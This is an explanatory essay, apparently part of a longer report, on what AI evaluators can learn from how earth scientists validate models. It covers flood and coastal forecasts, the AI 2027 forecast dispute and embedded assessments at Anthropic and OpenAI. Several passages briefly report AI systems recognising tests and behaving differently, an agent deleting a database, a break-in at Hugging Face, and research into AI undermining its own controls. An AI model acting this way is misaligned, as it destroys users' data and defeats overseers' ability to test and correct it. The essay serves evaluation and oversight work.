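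Replaying recorded conversations with a new system works best for single questions. When an agent takes a step that the older system didn't take, there is no record of what would have happened next, so someone has to simulate it. Caban cites an experiment on customer-service tasks in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI system played the customer. People may also ask a better system to do riskier work. The rare-event arithmetic still applies too, so a million replayed conversations without a failure would leave up to 30 failures a day possible at ten million uses a day.

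## Is an unvalidated number better than no number?

AI developers have to decide whether to release a model even when no test can give them a reliable failure rate, just as planners have to draw hazard lines on beaches they can't forecast. Some earth scientists think people would often decide better without a number. Others reply that people would then rely on guesses nobody can examine.

### The case against the number

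Orrin Pilkey, the geologist who wanted to abandon the Bruun rule, extended his criticism to other models in *Useless Arithmetic* (2007), written with his daughter Linda Pilkey-Jarvis, also a geologist. They object to models that try to predict exactly when, where and how much. One of their examples, summarised in Duke Today's *Book Assails Unrealistic Mathematical Models* (2007), is the Grand Banks cod fishery. It collapsed after Canadian scientists set catch limits using models according to which, the Pilkeys write, the banks "should still be full of fish".

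The Pilkeys' other main example is beach nourishment, in which engineers pump sand onto an eroded beach. To get federal money, an American agency has to predict how long the sand will last. Some beaches have needed new sand more than 20 times since the early 1960s. The Pilkeys say an agency that depends on such projects can adjust its model until a project qualifies.

Models can also displace fieldwork. Oreskes reports the complaint that scientists see modelling as "cutting-edge" and monitoring as "mundane", which may be why data-collection programmes are hard to sustain.

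The Pilkeys recommend qualitative models, which predict only the direction and rough size of a change. In a later article, *Useless arithmetic*, Pilkey-Jarvis and Pilkey (2008) argue that misplaced faith in quantitative models can seriously distort policy debates. One of their ten lessons for policy makers is that the only available model may not be a good one. That is a fair answer to planners who keep using the Bruun rule because they have no substitute.

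It is less clear what makes a model qualitative. The Pilkeys approve of hurricane-track forecasts and global climate models, which are full of equations. They also praised one forecast of the number of hurricanes in a season as purely qualitative. In *A Useless Case*, Kolata (2007), who was technical director of SIAM, a society for applied mathematics, found that the forecaster's method used standard probability formulas fitted to data. He also complained that the Pilkeys ignored the large literature on testing models and never explained why qualitative models would escape the same problems.

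### Grand Forks, 1997

Before the Red River flood, Grand Forks received both figures and a plain-language warning, so the case is relevant to both sides of the argument.

On 28 February the National Weather Service gave the two figures, 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet if a normal amount did. It gave no figure for a wetter spring, as its *Forecasting Methodology* acknowledges. The higher figure was roughly a median. According to *Service Delivery*, part of the agency's survey after the flood, the river equalled or exceeded that year's higher figure in 6 of the 12 years with outlooks between 1980 and 1997, so a dike built exactly that high would have failed about half the time.

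Many people nevertheless took the two figures for the lowest and highest levels the river could reach. Repetition made 49 feet seem more certain. Forecasters gave the figure in February and March, then kept citing it after a blizzard in early April, before they had worked out how much water the new snow held. The figure was also only 0.2 feet above the record set by a 1979 flood that the town had survived, so many residents found it reassuring.

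Grand Forks prepared for the river to reach 52 feet, 3 feet above the forecast, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003). Earlier forecasts there had missed by about 10 per cent, and a margin based on that record would have been 4.9 feet, for a total of 53.9. The dikes broke on 18 April, and the river later peaked at 54.35 feet. Grand Forks and its neighbour across the river lost about $3.6 billion.

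Much of the error came from converting the water's flow into a height. Forecasters do this with a rating curve fitted to past measurements, and in 1997 they had to extend it beyond the highest flow anyone had measured there. The Army Corps of Engineers had a different curve, which turned out to be more accurate.

Roger Pielke, who studied how local officials used the outlooks, concluded that misused predictions can leave people worse off than having none. *El Niño Policy Issues*, from Oceanography in the 21st Century, reprints his findings. It is hard to tell whether the outlooks left Grand Forks worse off. Without a forecast, the town might have prepared for a repeat of 1979, which would have left the dikes just as low. The early figures also helped the Army Corps obtain $8 million to start work on flood defences.

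The Weather Service gave its plain warning on 18 March, at a press conference in Washington, where it predicted "more water than you've ever seen before". The National Research Council reports that sales of flood insurance then rose dramatically. This is good evidence for the Pilkeys' view, because households could act on the warning without knowing how high the river would rise, although the people building the dikes needed to know that.

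### The case for the number

A dike has to have some height, and a planner who rejects the Bruun rule still has to draw the hazard line somewhere. Any line implies a distance that the shore may retreat. If the planner doesn't calculate that distance, it comes from somebody's judgement. That judgement may be excellent, but other people can't easily find out what it was based on.

A number is easier to challenge than a vague claim. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) retells one of the Pilkeys' cases, in which a model estimated that AIDS would kill 250,000 people in South Africa in 1999. Only 375,000 people died there that year of all causes, so AIDS would have had to account for two-thirds of them. Other models gave 143,000 and 92,000. The Pilkeys present this as a case of bad modelling, but the error came to light because the model gave a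 figure that could be compared with the total, as "a great many deaths" could not have been.

Carl Wunsch, an oceanographer who reviewed the book for American Scientist (2007), makes a similar point about Lord Kelvin's calculation of the age of the Earth. Kelvin's answer was far too low, partly because he didn't know about radioactivity. But he had stated his assumptions openly, so others could debate them, and his result clearly contradicted the evidence from geology and evolution. Wunsch considers this successful science, though he says the calculation would have been a poor basis for building a geothermal power plant.

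The advantage disappears if nobody can follow the calculation. Wunsch describes programs with hundreds of thousands of lines of code that no single person understands. A number from one of these programs may be harder to question than an expert's guess, because the expert can answer questions about the guess.

Wunsch agrees with the Pilkeys that people often misuse models, but he wanted them to say more about how to make decisions when science can't supply a good forecast. The ecologist Stephen Carpenter, in Issues in Science and Technology's *No model for policymaking*, thinks their distinction between quantitative and qualitative models is beside the point. In his view, somebody in each of the abuses they describe used an opaque model to understate the uncertainty and close off debate. That seems right for the cod and the beaches, but it fits Grand Forks less well, since the forecasters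 there hid nothing and still misled people.

### Scenarios instead of forecasts

Oreskes prefers "what if" scenarios to predictions only for the distant future. She would keep short-range predictions because scientists can use them to test a model. She distrusts long-range forecasts partly because of their record. The political scientist William Ascher found that most of the development projects he studied earned less than forecast, and so little that no one would have funded them had the forecasts been accurate.

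However, the two figures for Grand Forks were already scenarios, one for a dry spring and the other for a normal spring, and people still treated them as a minimum and a maximum. Oreskes suggests that the Weather Service could have simply told the town to prepare for unprecedented flooding. This would have removed the false maximum, but the town would not have known how high to build.

The Weather Service moved towards giving the probability of each river level. This is more useful to a dike builder, who can choose what risk to accept. But in the agency's survey, some people asked for a single best estimate. Some wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value, and others wanted a range only if it was narrow, such as 2 feet. The forecast at Grand Forks was too uncertain to justify a range that narrow.

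The town later built a massive levee system. In 2009, officials there considered adding clay to the top in case the river rose higher than forecast, according to MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009).

### Sensitivity auditing

Another approach is to keep the number but investigate where it came from. Modellers already use sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output changes when the inputs do. Saltelli and colleagues propose sensitivity auditing, which extends this to the people and purposes behind a model. An auditor asks who built the model and what they stood to gain, which assumptions it depends on, and whether it answers the right question.

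Their best example is a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of about 110 in the country. The government had asked what the risk would be *if* the link between power lines and leukaemia was causal. Auditors found 35 assumptions behind the answer, some of them unstated in the report. Experts ranked the assumptions by their likely effect on the result, and those with the largest effect also tended to have the weakest support. The most troublesome were in figures the modellers had taken from other fields, so checking the modellers' own arithmetic would not have exposed them.

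*When All Models Are Wrong*, by Saltelli and Silvio Funtowicz in Issues in Science and Technology, gives another example, from flood control. Modellers had spent years comparing flood defences without considering storing water upstream. One reason was that their program filled in every hollow in the landscape so that all the water flowed downhill. The option came up only after local people joined the work.

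Saltelli and Funtowicz also object to analyses that change one input at a time. A model with ten uncertain inputs, each of which could be high or low, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Changing one input at a time from the standard settings tests only ten of them and misses any case in which two errors make each other worse.

They admit that opponents of a regulation could use audits to obstruct it, but think openness is still the better defence. An audit also can't supply the evidence that a number lacks. The Dutch auditors showed that the estimate depended on a causal link, but they couldn't show whether the link existed.

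### AI 2027

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. Part of its appeal was its technical appendices, which included a numerical model of when AI developers would have a "superhuman coder". The group defined this roughly as an AI system that can do an AI researcher's programming work 30 times as fast and as cheaply as the researcher.

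The main input was METR's work on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do about half of the one-hour tasks, but it succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes, which is its 80 per cent time horizon. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months in 2024 and early 2025.

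The simpler of the project's two methods extends this trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. One forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, set that threshold at a month and a half of work, and the other, Eli Lifland, set it at ten years. Both started from a horizon of 15 minutes, doubling about every 4.5 months. They gave a probability of about 40 per cent to steady doubling and about 40 per cent to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. They also added a speed-up because better AI would help with AI research.

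A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the model's code and published a long critique in June 2025. The main target was the faster curve. Its doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on, and the total time for an endless series of them is finite:

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

So the curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, whether AI systems start at 15 minutes or at a billionth of a second. It could still be a fair approximation for a year or two, but its shape would need some justification other than the formula. The project offered a few short arguments, for example that a person who can do one-month tasks needs few new skills for two-month ones, but titotal found them weak.

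titotal also ran the model backwards, as a hindcast. It implied that AI research was going about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3 to 30 per cent.

METR had only 11 data points, and many curves could fit them. titotal drew six, without endorsing any, to show how much the answer depended on the choice:

| Assumption about the horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
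|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s faster curve, with Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The rate of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The project preferred its second method, which starts by estimating when AI will match the best human score on a benchmark of AI research tasks. The appendix included a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. A graph the group shared publicly did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that the graph was unrepresentative.

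### The reply, and what has happened since

The group thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding the errors and promised corrections. Lifland had already released a revised model that allowed for uncertainty in how quickly the doublings shorten. Its median date for a superhuman coder was 2030 by the preferred method. titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

The group did not concede the main point. Lifland argued that forecasting when powerful AI will arrive is important, that any forecast needs some intuitive estimates, and that publishing those estimates in a model is more open than offering a date with a vague justification. The group also challenged its critics to produce something better.

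The critique supports part of this argument, since titotal could find the 45-month limit only because the group had published its method and code. But few of the people who saw the graphs were going to read the code. The history of the Bruun rule also shows that a lack of alternatives doesn't make a model reliable.

A rough check is now possible. A horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 that doubles every seven months reaches 2 hours by December 2026. Doubling every 4.5 months gives about 6 hours, and the faster curve gives about 16, before adding any extra speed-up from AI research. AI systems now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These are not METR's tasks, and "often" may mean less than 80 per cent of the time, but the seven-month trend looks too slow. Anyone who dismissed the faster curves as alarmist would probably have underestimated progress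 over the past two years.

With the extra speed-up and Jurkovic's settings, however, the model's faster curve passes a month and a half by mid-2026. No publicly known system has become a superhuman coder, and AI systems fell far short of human researchers in Epoch AI's test of inventing a machine-learning technique. That curve was therefore too fast, but this doesn't refute the whole forecast, which spread its probability over many years. The story's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, still three months away, and even in 2025 none of the authors gave 2027 as their median date for superintelligence.

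### When a number helps

A number is worth having when people can bound its error, the decision can tolerate an error of that size, and the people using the number know what it is.

At Grand Forks the forecasters could have estimated the error from their own record. Five feet was a large error, but higher dikes, or a plan to give up some streets as Fargo did, might have allowed for it. People didn't know that the river was about as likely as not to rise above 49 feet. Publishing the forecast with its likely error would probably have helped them more than publishing no number.

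The Bruun rule's error on a particular beach is much harder to limit. That is acceptable for screening, where a mistake usually leads to a wasted survey or a delay, but a homeowner on the wrong side of a hazard line can lose far more. Similarly, the tax company could give its system to accountants who check every answer, long before it had good enough evidence to let customers rely on it.

In 2025, nobody could put a useful limit on the error in *AI 2027*'s dates. For the end of 2026, defensible curves gave anything from 2 hours to well over a month. The forecast was still enough for someone who needed to know only whether very capable AI might arrive soon and could prepare without losing much if it didn't, but not for anyone whose plans would fail if the date was wrong by three years.

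titotal recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that such plans are hard to choose without at least a vague idea of how likely each outcome is. Another participant in the debate suggested a compromise: forecasters who can't say why their median should be 2030 rather than 2035 should report both years and everything between them.

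## Which earth-science tests can AI evaluators borrow?

Hydrologists and coastal scientists have several tests to estimate how wrong a model's predictions are likely to be, and AI evaluators could copy most of them. Some of these tests are easier to run for an AI system than for an aquifer, and others are harder.

### How an AI system differs from an aquifer

Nobody can refill an aquifer and run the 1960s again with less pumping, but a tester can give 100 copies of an AI system the same task, change one sentence of the instructions and run them all again. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar when it replayed Mythos 5's attack with extra facts. Testers can also often read the system's written reasoning, and developers can keep old versions for later comparison. However, nobody can copy the system's users or the rest of the world it works in, so it is still an open system when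 in use.

In other respects, an aquifer is easier to test than an AI system. Calibrating a model to the water levels in wells leaves the aquifer unchanged, but training an AI system to do well on a test changes the system itself, and can raise its score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. An AI system may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

Earth scientists can also check models against conservation laws. NSF NCAR, an American centre for atmospheric research, asks whether AI weather systems conserve mass, energy and moisture, as the real atmosphere does. A system that creates water from nothing has a fault, however good its average forecast. No such law stops an agent that has fixed 99 bugs from deleting a database while fixing the hundredth. The nearest substitute is a restriction that people impose, such as denying the agent permission to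 open the database. This prevents the deletion only if somebody has set it up correctly, which didn't happen in Anthropic's four incidents.

Finally, AI systems don't last long. The leading Anthropic system in Epoch AI's tests was Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. By contrast, the Arizona aquifer still existed when Konikow's audit of the forecast appeared, 12 years after the forecast period ended.

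### A stated purpose

Suppose a supplier claims that its coding agent can maintain the software for a hotel booking website unsupervised. Nobody can test this claim as it stands, because "maintain" could mean anything from correcting a spelling mistake to rebuilding the payment system.

The company therefore writes down what the evaluation is for, which is to decide whether the agent may, for six months, fix reported bugs and update the site's libraries (ready-made code written by other people) without a programmer approving each change. The agent is not allowed to touch payments. The company also records the agent's version, tools and permissions, because a result for one set-up may not hold for another.

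This applies Parker's adequacy for purpose to a test, and it makes clear which decision the result can support. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, already includes a similar commitment to test a system with tools like those developers expect its users to give it.

The main obstacle is that developers sell one system for thousands of uses. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that developers deliberately leave these systems open-ended, which makes it hard to define what to measure and leads to vague targets such as "general intelligence". The hotel company has an easier job than the developer because it is responsible only for its own website.

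### Limits of acceptability

The company gets about 100 bug reports a month, so the agent would handle 600 in six months. If the agent gives up on a bug, a programmer can fix it later. The company decides that its programmers could cope with 60 abandoned bugs in that time, so the agent has to fix at least 90 per cent.

A change that deletes bookings or exceeds the agent's permissions is much worse. Suppose the company could survive six such faults in six months, or 1 per cent of the jobs. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower than that, the company needs to see the agent handle about 300 bug reports (3 / 0.01) without a serious fault. This is the second part of the pass mark, and it also sets the size of the test.

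That standard is strict. An agent that causes a serious fault once in 500 jobs, or about once in the six months, would fail it 45 per cent of the time. The company could allow one fault and use a bigger test, but it has to choose before seeing any results.

Developers who follow the EU Code make a similar commitment. For each large-scale risk, they define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the system has not reached, and explain how they will use these levels to decide whether the risk is acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that companies will therefore have to decide beforehand which capabilities are unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around release.

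A limit is less useful when the result falls close to it. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and added that it might plausibly have exceeded two. METR read both versions and calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's systems had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A rule set in advance for estimates whose range includes the limit would have left Anthropic less room to choose its wording afterwards. The hotel company could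 decide, for instance, to give a borderline agent another 300 jobs.

### Blind tests on hidden tasks

For its test, the company picks 300 bug reports and 60 library updates from its records. Staff restore the software to its state before each job, give the agent the original request and have a programmer judge the result. Neither the supplier nor the agent has seen the programmers' solutions, so a high score can't come from memorised answers. The ShoreShop modellers likewise had not seen the hidden shorelines.

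Several AI testers, including Gray Swan, already keep their tasks private. But a tester usually has to send the tasks to the developer's computers to run them. Under the EU Code, developers promise not to store, analyse or train their systems on outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission. That promise applies to assessments of large-scale risks, so the hotel company would need similar terms in its contract.

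A hidden test also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the supplier learns the score, adjusts the agent and tries again ten times, the tasks have become calibration data, even if nobody at the supplier has read them.

### Developing on one kind of task, testing on another

Before the test, staff have to write the agent's instructions and choose its tools. Suppose they use a few dozen other bug reports to do this, one at a time, and start each time from software that their programmers have kept in good order. In use, the agent will have to build on its own earlier changes for six months. A differential split-sample test should therefore include work on software that the agent has already changed.

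The company could take the site as it was a year ago and give the agent 60 jobs in their original order, without anybody tidying up between them. Staff would then compare its results on the last 20 jobs with those on the same 20 done separately. Some of the later bugs may never arise in the agent's version of the software, so staff would have to drop those jobs. If the agent fixes 19 of the 20 separately but only 14 at the end of the sequence, its own changes have probably made the software harder to work on. Twenty jobs are too few to be sure, but unlike hydrologists, the company can run the same year again on five more copies.

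NSF NCAR applies the same principle to AI weather systems. It wants them to perform well in conditions outside the range of their training data, and doesn't consider a test on withheld data sufficient.

"Outside" is harder to define for a coding agent. A hydrologist knows which years a model was fitted to and can say that the test years were 15 per cent drier. The hotel company knows which jobs its own staff used to set up the agent, but probably not what the supplier used to train it. There is also no scale for how much harder a sequence of 600 jobs is than one of 60.

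### Simple baselines

Suppose the agent fixes 285 of the 300 bugs and completes 45 of the 60 library updates, with no serious faults. Its overall score is 330 out of 360, or about 92 per cent.

The company also tries a short script that installs each update and keeps it if the site's automatic tests still pass. The script can't fix bugs, but it completes 51 of the 60 updates. A score like the ones that hydrologists use compares the two:

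skill = 1 − (agent's failures) / (baseline's failures)

For the updates, this gives 1 − 15 / 9, or about −0.67, so the agent is worse than the script. For all 360 jobs it gives 1 − 30 / 309, or 0.90, but only because the script fails on all 300 bug reports. The company's programmers are a fairer baseline for those. If records show they had to redo 12 of the same 300 fixes, the agent's 15 failures look respectable. The sensible decision is to leave the updates to the script and consider the agent only for bugs.

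NSF NCAR compares AI weather systems with traditional models in much the same way, and Epoch AI holds AI systems to the standard it sets for its staff. But human baselines are often expensive unless the human work already exists, as it does here. Suppliers also have little reason to advertise that a free script does part of the job better.

The company could discover this weakness only because it had the result of every job, not just the overall figure of 92 per cent. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should normally publish each question, the test conditions, the system's reply and its score. Every test run produces this information, but testers routinely discard it once they have the average. To show that publication is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million replies from 444 AI systems to more than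 160,000 questions.

Publishing everything conflicts with the need to keep tasks hidden from developers, who may train on whatever is public. According to the paper, that problem is manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly supported claims. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each task's type and result straight away, and the task itself once the tester has stopped using it.

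### A post-audit after six months

Before letting the agent start on bug reports, the company writes down two predictions based on the test: the agent will fix 95 per cent of the bugs and cause no more than about six serious faults.

After six months, an outside programmer reviews 200 of the 600 jobs, chosen at random so that they include changes nobody has complained about, and finds that the agent fixed 77 per cent. Part of the error may come from the mix of jobs, just as part of the error in a groundwater forecast may come from the assumed pumping. In the test, the agent had fixed 98 per cent of 250 routine bugs and 80 per cent of 50 complex ones, but in use half of the bugs were complex.

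| | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Prediction from the test, with five routine bugs to each complex one | 95% |
| The same test results, with the real mix of half and half | 89% |
| What the programmer found | 77% |

The test overestimated the agent's performance by 18 points. The mix of bugs accounted for 6 of those points, and the other 12 came from the agent doing worse than in the test on the same kinds of bug. With samples of this size, chance could explain a gap of about 8 points, so something else was probably wrong too.

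The agent may have gradually made the software harder to maintain. The earlier sequence of 60 jobs covered less than three weeks' work, so it could have missed such a decline, just as the short dry spells in Australian river records didn't show what a long drought would do. To check, a programmer new to the site could make the same ten changes to a pre-trial copy and to the current version, and compare the times. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using monitoring in a similar way. If it shows that people often misunderstand AI-written code that works, testers should start measuring how readable the code is.

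The company also counts the serious faults in all 600 jobs, including any that the outside programmer turned up.

Few AI developers have published anything like a post-audit. METR's review of the early-warning threshold came about three months after the report it examined, but it reassessed the evidence for a past claim and did not compare a forecast with later events. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misbehaviour by its systems, and came with six reports. Such reports could supply part of a post-audit, which would also need the number of tasks and the company's predictions.

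### What the EU Code means by validity

The EU Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose AI on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's safety chapter covers risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control, but not how well an agent does ordinary tasks such as fixing a hotel website.

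Under the Code, evaluations of these risks should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting". Developers can show it with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and measures to keep test questions out of training. External validity means people can use the results as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment", where "model" means the AI system.

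The second definition nearly requires a grounded result, but the suggested evidence is weaker. The examples are descriptions of the test environment, its variety, and its differences from the real world. A developer could supply all of these without comparing any prediction with what happened. Similarly, a detailed description of how a wave tank differs from a beach is useful, but it doesn't show whether the beach will retreat.

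Other parts of the Code could fill this gap. Developers commit to monitoring their systems after release, and to a safety margin that allows for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". They can't know that accuracy unless somebody has checked earlier assessments, so a serious reading of this phrase would require post-audits.

The Code also provides for outside evaluators, unless the system is no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. That is long enough for a blind test, but a post-audit would have to come later.

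### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The developer holds the training data, the early versions and the records of use, so outsiders can't do much of this work without its help. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the final version is not enough. The break-in at Hugging Face came from a system at a much earlier stage of development, so no test of the final version could have caught it.

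In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It wants evaluators to see this information and publish reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has no veto over what METR publishes. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

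METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions in full, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also reports that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Readers of the assessment have to accept METR's interpretation or suspend judgement, because they can't reanalyse the evidence as readers of a groundwater study can by fitting another model to data from the same wells.

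OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements, announced in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is to spend six weeks assessing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. This is "model evaluation" in the US Environmental Protection Agency's sense, because Transluce is assessing the tests rather than the AI system.

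Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the terms of the pilot. Transluce takes no payment and controls the text of its report. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and may ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about systems that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. If Apollo Research is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public will learn the least about systems at the stage when those risks arise.

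Apollo Research has a longer assignment, in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether AI systems try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo, treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of the promise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that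 OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is reasonable if publication would show attackers an unfixed weakness. The EU Code normally limits such delays to 30 business days for evaluators who test a system after its release.

Some secrecy is justified, but a developer rarely needs to hide its predictions. It can state that an agent will cause fewer than one serious fault in 100 jobs without revealing how it trained the agent. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around such safety claims, which outsiders would try to verify or falsify. If the claims are precise and public, people can still check them against events after the assessors have left.

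### Aircraft, cars and medicines

Weidinger and colleagues want AI evaluators to learn from industries that test products. Engineers test an aircraft in simulations before anyone flies in it, and drug companies test in stages to limit the risk to patients. Monitoring continues after release. Reports to an American database of vaccine side effects helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation, which led to a warning and different dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

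These industries have also changed what they measure as they gained experience. Work on car safety first focused on drivers' mistakes, then on how well a car protects its passengers, and later included pedestrians. Weidinger and colleagues argue that such progress needed public institutions with money and legal powers, which AI evaluation largely lacked. They cite a finding that by December 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of generative AI evaluations had considered how people and AI systems interact.

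For the hotel company, medicine is in some ways a better guide than earth science. The agent could first work on a copy of the site, then on the real one with a programmer approving each change, and only then alone. The company could also assign bugs at random to the agent or to a programmer, as METR did in its trials, which would give it a fairer baseline than old records. Hydrologists can't run either kind of experiment on an aquifer, and their tests partly make up for that.

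But product testing works best when the product and its use stay fairly constant. A drug keeps the same formula for years and treats a named disease, whereas an AI system may change within weeks and be used for almost anything. A trial also can't include situations that are too rare or too dangerous to create. In those situations, AI evaluators are closer to the Yucca Mountain modellers, who can check parts of a forecast but not the whole. Weidinger and colleagues themselves recommend comparing tests before release with monitoring afterwards and using the differences to improve the tests, which is effectively a post-audit.

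### Cost and speed

Good tests are expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running the HELM benchmark once on 30 AI systems in 2022 required $38,000 in fees to commercial developers and 20,000 hours on specialised chips. Outside assessors also need steady funding, though METR said in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months.

The hotel company's plan takes much less work. Checking would take 380 hours if a programmer needs half an hour to grade each of the 360 test jobs and an hour to review each of the 200 audited ones. At three hours a bug, the 600 bug reports would have taken programmers 1,800 hours, so checking would use up about a fifth of the time the agent is supposed to save. That is a lot of work for one decision, but it would cost the company much less than losing the hotels' bookings.

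The harder objection is that after six months the supplier will probably have replaced the agent. The company can still use the audit to check its test. If the test overestimates three successive versions by 10, 12 and 14 points, the company can reasonably expect the fourth to do about 12 points worse than its test score. Weather forecasters correct their models in a similar way, although a fourth agent may differ from the first three more than next week's weather differs from last week's.

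To build up such a record, the company has to keep its test the same, but it also has to replace the tasks to keep them hidden. It can do both by choosing new tasks by the same rule each time, for example 250 routine bugs and 50 complex ones from the most recent months. A public benchmark with a fixed list of questions has no new tasks to draw from.
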